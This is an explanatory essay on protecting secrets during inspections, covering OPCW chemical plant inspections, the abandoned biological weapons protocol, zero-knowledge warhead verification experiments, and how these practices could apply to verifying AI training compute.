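Auditors in Illinois will see a developer's documents without redactions, but arms inspectors often see less because the states they inspect have secrets they would never show a foreigner. Negotiators and scientists have developed two main ways to protect these secrets during inspections. Under managed access, the inspected side may cover equipment and negotiate what the inspectors see. An information barrier is a device that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail". Chemical companies have been inspected under managed access since the 1990s, while information barriers for nuclear warheads have rarely been used outside the laboratory.

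### What a chemical plant may cover up

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans the development, production and use of chemical weapons. Many of their ingredients also have ordinary uses, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to commercial plants. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for inspected companies, says Britain receives about ten inspections a year, some of which can last 96 hours.

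Inspectors compare a plant's declaration with its production records, invoices and stocks. At plants that handle the listed chemicals, they also calculate a mass balance. If a plant made 100 tonnes of a chemical, sold 80 and has 15 in its tanks, its operator has to explain the other five.

This work takes inspectors through sales records and control rooms that a competitor would love to see. The convention's rules for challenge inspections, which one member state can demand if it suspects another of cheating, allow the host to protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the host may

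- remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present;
- have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

British companies may use similar measures in routine inspections. But a host that covers something must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that it is not breaking the treaty. It might lift part of the cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

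The UK government advises companies to use these measures sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more questions. If inspectors can't see enough, they may record an "uncertainty", which suggests to every member state that the host is not complying. The company could then face prosecution for refusing access or keeping poor records.

#### Samples, notes and staff

A full analysis of a sample could reveal how a company makes its product. Inspectors take samples only occasionally, and the plant's own staff collect them while the inspectors watch. The analysis normally happens on site or at another agreed place in the country. Samples go to the OPCW's designated laboratories only as a last resort.

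The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* forbids inspectors from recording anything they notice by chance that is unrelated to the treaty. Plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one plant may stay locked up at that plant. In Britain, the inspected company reviews the draft report and can ask for changes to protect sensitive business information. Before the inspection team leaves, British officials check that it has erased its computers' hard drives and is not taking any documents without the company's consent.

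Each OPCW employee signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it, and the general ban on disclosing confidential information in the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex has no end date. A state also gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about it. The OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) rates a document's sensitivity partly by the damage its release could do, including to a company, and partly by the advantage it could give someone else. By that test, a forecast of a training run would usually be more sensitive than the record of a finished one.

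#### When a secret gets out

If a member state alleges a breach, the head of the OPCW must investigate promptly. Staff who broke the rules face disciplinary measures and, in serious cases, may lose their immunity from prosecution. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a state and the organization. Under the annex, however, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, and companies have no claim of their own.

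The OPCW's best-known confidentiality breach concerned an inquiry into a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, and had little to do with trade secrets. An internal engineering assessment from the inquiry appeared online in 2019. In February 2020, an investigation ordered by the OPCW's head found that two former inspectors had violated confidentiality rules over the inquiry. Outsiders have also tried to break into the OPCW's systems. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught Russian intelligence officers whose car, parked beside the OPCW's headquarters, held equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

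No public case seems to show a company losing a trade secret through an OPCW inspection. That is encouraging, but a company might never learn how a competitor discovered its process, or might keep quiet if it did. The UK government notes that no state has yet requested a challenge inspection. States have therefore tested managed access in its hardest setting only through practice exercises.

### The protocol that the United States rejected

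The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to change this, and by spring 2001 they had a complete draft. Under it, states would have declared certain laboratories and plants, accepted visits to some of them, and allowed investigations of suspected violations.

The secrecy rules resembled those for chemical weapons. The new organization would have had to work as unintrusively as possible and request only the information it needed. Negotiators put disputed wording in square brackets, and one version of the confidentiality article had only four sets, with six more in its annex.

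In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. He objected that it would endanger secrets and that it would not catch cheats. The negotiations ended without a protocol.

American drug companies had long opposed routine visits because they worried, with some reason, about their secrets. A chemical sample shows what a product contains, but a thief with a few cells of a company's production strain could grow as many more as needed. Supporters of the protocol replied that hosts could use managed access and that American chemical companies already accepted inspections under similar rules. Several governments, including Britain's, had also held practice visits and reported that companies could protect their secrets.

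The objection about cheating was harder to answer, because a laboratory can grow dangerous germs in the same equipment it uses for vaccines and clean it before visitors arrive. Supporters replied that the visits did not have to prove compliance, because together with declarations and investigations they would make cheating riskier and more expensive. They also argued that the alternative was a treaty with no inspections. Some critics added that American negotiators had themselves pushed for limits that weakened the draft.

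The two objections are hard to resolve together, because letting hosts cover more makes companies' secrets safer but also makes cheating easier to hide. If Mahley was right that visits could not detect germ weapons, the protocol would have failed even if it had protected trade secrets perfectly.

### A box that neither side trusts

The operators of a chemical plant can cover equipment that has nothing to do with weapons, but a nuclear warhead is both the secret and the object inspectors need to check. Treaties such as New START avoided this problem by limiting and counting missiles and bombers. An agreement to dismantle individual warheads would require inspectors to tell real ones from dummies, and the measurements that can do this also reveal the design.

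An information barrier hides those measurements and shows the inspector only a red or green light. The device can check agreed attributes, such as whether the object contains a minimum mass of plutonium, or compare the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. In their 2012 conference paper *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out that the host knows the thresholds used in an attribute check, and therefore knows exactly what cheating will go undetected.

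Each side also fears that the other has rigged the device. The host has to be sure that the device doesn't store or transmit the secret measurements. The inspector has to be sure that the green light reflects a real measurement, even though the host has probably had the device between inspections. Building the device together doesn't remove either fear, and every added component makes it harder to examine. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, write that proving a barrier free of hidden functions is "exceedingly difficult" and may never be possible to everyone's satisfaction.

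### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted a test that never recorded the secret. They explain the idea with an example in which Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number.

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. Within each pair, both buckets hold the same large, random number of marbles.
2. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match.
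3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
4. Bob counts the marbles in both buckets.

If each bag holds 137 marbles and each bucket already holds 4,812, Bob counts 4,949 in each bucket after the bags are emptied into them. He knows the bags match, but he can't work out how many marbles they held because he never learned how many were in the buckets to begin with. If Alice had rigged one pair to hide a difference between the bags, she would have avoided detection only if Bob had left that pair unopened, a one-in-ten chance.

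*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) applies this idea to warheads. A beam of neutrons passes through a warhead and makes an image, somewhat like an X-ray. The detectors behind the warhead are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The detectors have no electronics in which either side could hide anything.

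Suppose a detector collects 1,200 bubbles with nothing in front of it and 700 behind a genuine warhead. The host secretly loads it with 500 bubbles in advance. Measuring a genuine warhead adds 700, for a total of 1,200. Every other detector also ends at about 1,200, whatever the warhead's design, so the inspector sees a uniform count that they could have predicted. If part of the warhead is missing and 800 bubbles form instead, the total is 1,300.

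The inspector randomly assigns the preloaded detectors to the warheads, so the host can't reliably match a fake warhead with detectors prepared to hide it. With two objects, Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

#### What the experiments found

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried this with two-inch cubes of steel and aluminum in place of a warhead. They tested four fakes and one object that matched the reference.

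| Object | Chance that a matching object would look at least this different |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added | Practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminum | 1.3% |

A test that rejected only results below 1% would have accepted the last fake. Longer exposures or repeated tests would help catch such fakes. Philippe and colleagues calculate that if the measurement misses a mismatch 10% of the time, a host who presents nine fakes and one genuine reference has a 19% chance of escaping detection in one round. The chance of escaping detection in two independent rounds would be under 4%.

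The experiment used simple objects in one position and no nuclear material. Princeton University (2016) listed the remaining problems, including how to confirm that the reference warhead is real and how to use neutron beams safely near actual warheads.

*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, had already criticized the 2014 proposal. Without a trusted reference, the test shows only that the objects match, so they could all be empty containers. A small error can also reveal an honest host's secrets. If an object is slightly out of line, its edges show up in the pattern, and if the neutron source fails to switch on, the inspector sees the secret preload. Repeating a test takes almost no time on a computer, but each neutron measurement could take hours.

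Vavrek and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested another method that is better at recognizing materials. They shone high-energy light through an object onto a foil whose composition the host keeps secret. Each isotope, or variety of an element, absorbs and re-emits light at its own energies. The detectors record a mixture of signals from the object and the foil, and the inspector compares it with the mixture from a genuine warhead. The method distinguished depleted uranium from lead of almost the same mass per unit area, which the original Princeton test might have confused. But the inspector sees the mixed measurements rather than just a flat pattern, so some information might get out. In *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, Hecla and Danagoulian (2017) propose a neutron version that revealed nothing about the design, but they tested it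 only in simulations.

### How AI computing differs

Someone who steals a warhead design still needs plutonium and a factory to build the weapon, while someone who copies a model's weights needs only chips to run it. Managed access can still work if an inspector briefly sees under a cover, but one unchecked storage drive could carry away a whole model. Copying also limits what an agreement can achieve, because inspectors can't confirm that a company has deleted every copy of a model the way they can watch a warhead being dismantled.

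Comparing two AI models is much easier than comparing two warheads, because the verifier can compare their hashes without a neutron beam or careful physical alignment. The verifier still needs a trusted reference. With warheads, an inspector might pick one at random from a deployed missile. The AI equivalent would be to pick answers at random from the service that customers use, and check in a sealed room or with a zero-knowledge proof that the declared model produced them.

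#### When the evidence is the secret

Managed access works best when inspectors can see the evidence without seeing the secret. A chemical plant's operator can cover an unrelated reactor and still show inspectors the plant's stock records. In a data center, the network records that identify training also reveal the developer's setup, so withholding them would also withhold the evidence of training.

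A mass balance for computing has a similar problem, because it would add up chip-hours and a rival wants to know the total. Chemical inspections offer a partial answer. Many ordinary plants declare their production only as a range, though inspectors may see the exact records at the plant.

The warhead test doesn't reveal a warhead's design because an honest result is the same for every design. A yes-or-no rule on compute can come close to this, since the verifier expects the answer "below the cap", but a rule that requires a total or a date can't, because the verifier learns something new from the answer. Baker and colleagues use confidentiality to mean protecting sensitive information, "especially models, data, and code". A verification system could protect all three and still reveal when a company will finish its next model.

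#### Secrets that expire

A warhead design can stay secret for decades, but an AI training schedule loses most of its value within months, so a five-year secrecy agreement would be long enough to protect nearly every schedule an inspector saw.

AI inspections would have to move faster than chemical weapons inspections, however. In a challenge inspection, the host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country and may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. In those five days, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform 1.7 × 10^25 operations, more than the EU's threshold. The company could also delete a job's files in minutes, whereas chemicals often leave traces. Managed access would therefore make it too easy for a dishonest company to hide violations, unless it had already committed to its records in a way that would expose later changes.

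Rapid change also makes inspection equipment harder to trust. Two states might spend years examining a device used to inspect a warhead that will stay in service for decades. AI developers replace chips and software much more often, so the states would have to keep re-examining any device that depended on the details of either.

### Practices worth copying

Several arms-control practices could work for AI computing with some changes.

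| Practice | Use in AI inspections | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| The host may withhold something but must show compliance another way | A claim of trade secrecy would not end an inquiry | Agree on the other evidence in advance, since some records can't be separated from the secret |
| Analysts look only for listed chemicals | Software answers only agreed questions about the records | Both sides must examine the software |
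| The inspector chooses at the last minute | The verifier picks records after the developer has committed to them | Few, because repeating a digital check is usually cheaper |
| Sensitive papers stay at the plant | Logs and weights stay in the data center | Stricter checks on equipment that leaves |

Marleau and colleagues thought that letting the inspector choose at the last minute could be valuable even without the rest of the warhead test. This step needs no new hardware, so an auditor could use it on a developer's job log now.

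The OPCW's exemption from liability seems a poor model for AI. A developer whose plans leaked could lose a lot of money within months, and disciplining the inspector would not recover it. Developers would probably accept inspections more readily if the inspecting body carried insurance or contributed to a compensation fund.

Mahley's objection about cheating applies less to frontier training than to germ weapons. A secret laboratory can fit in an ordinary building, but a frontier training cluster can't, so inspectors have a better chance of finding a hidden cluster without searching every office. They lose some of that advantage if a rule also covers small training runs, and most of it if the rule covers copies of finished models.
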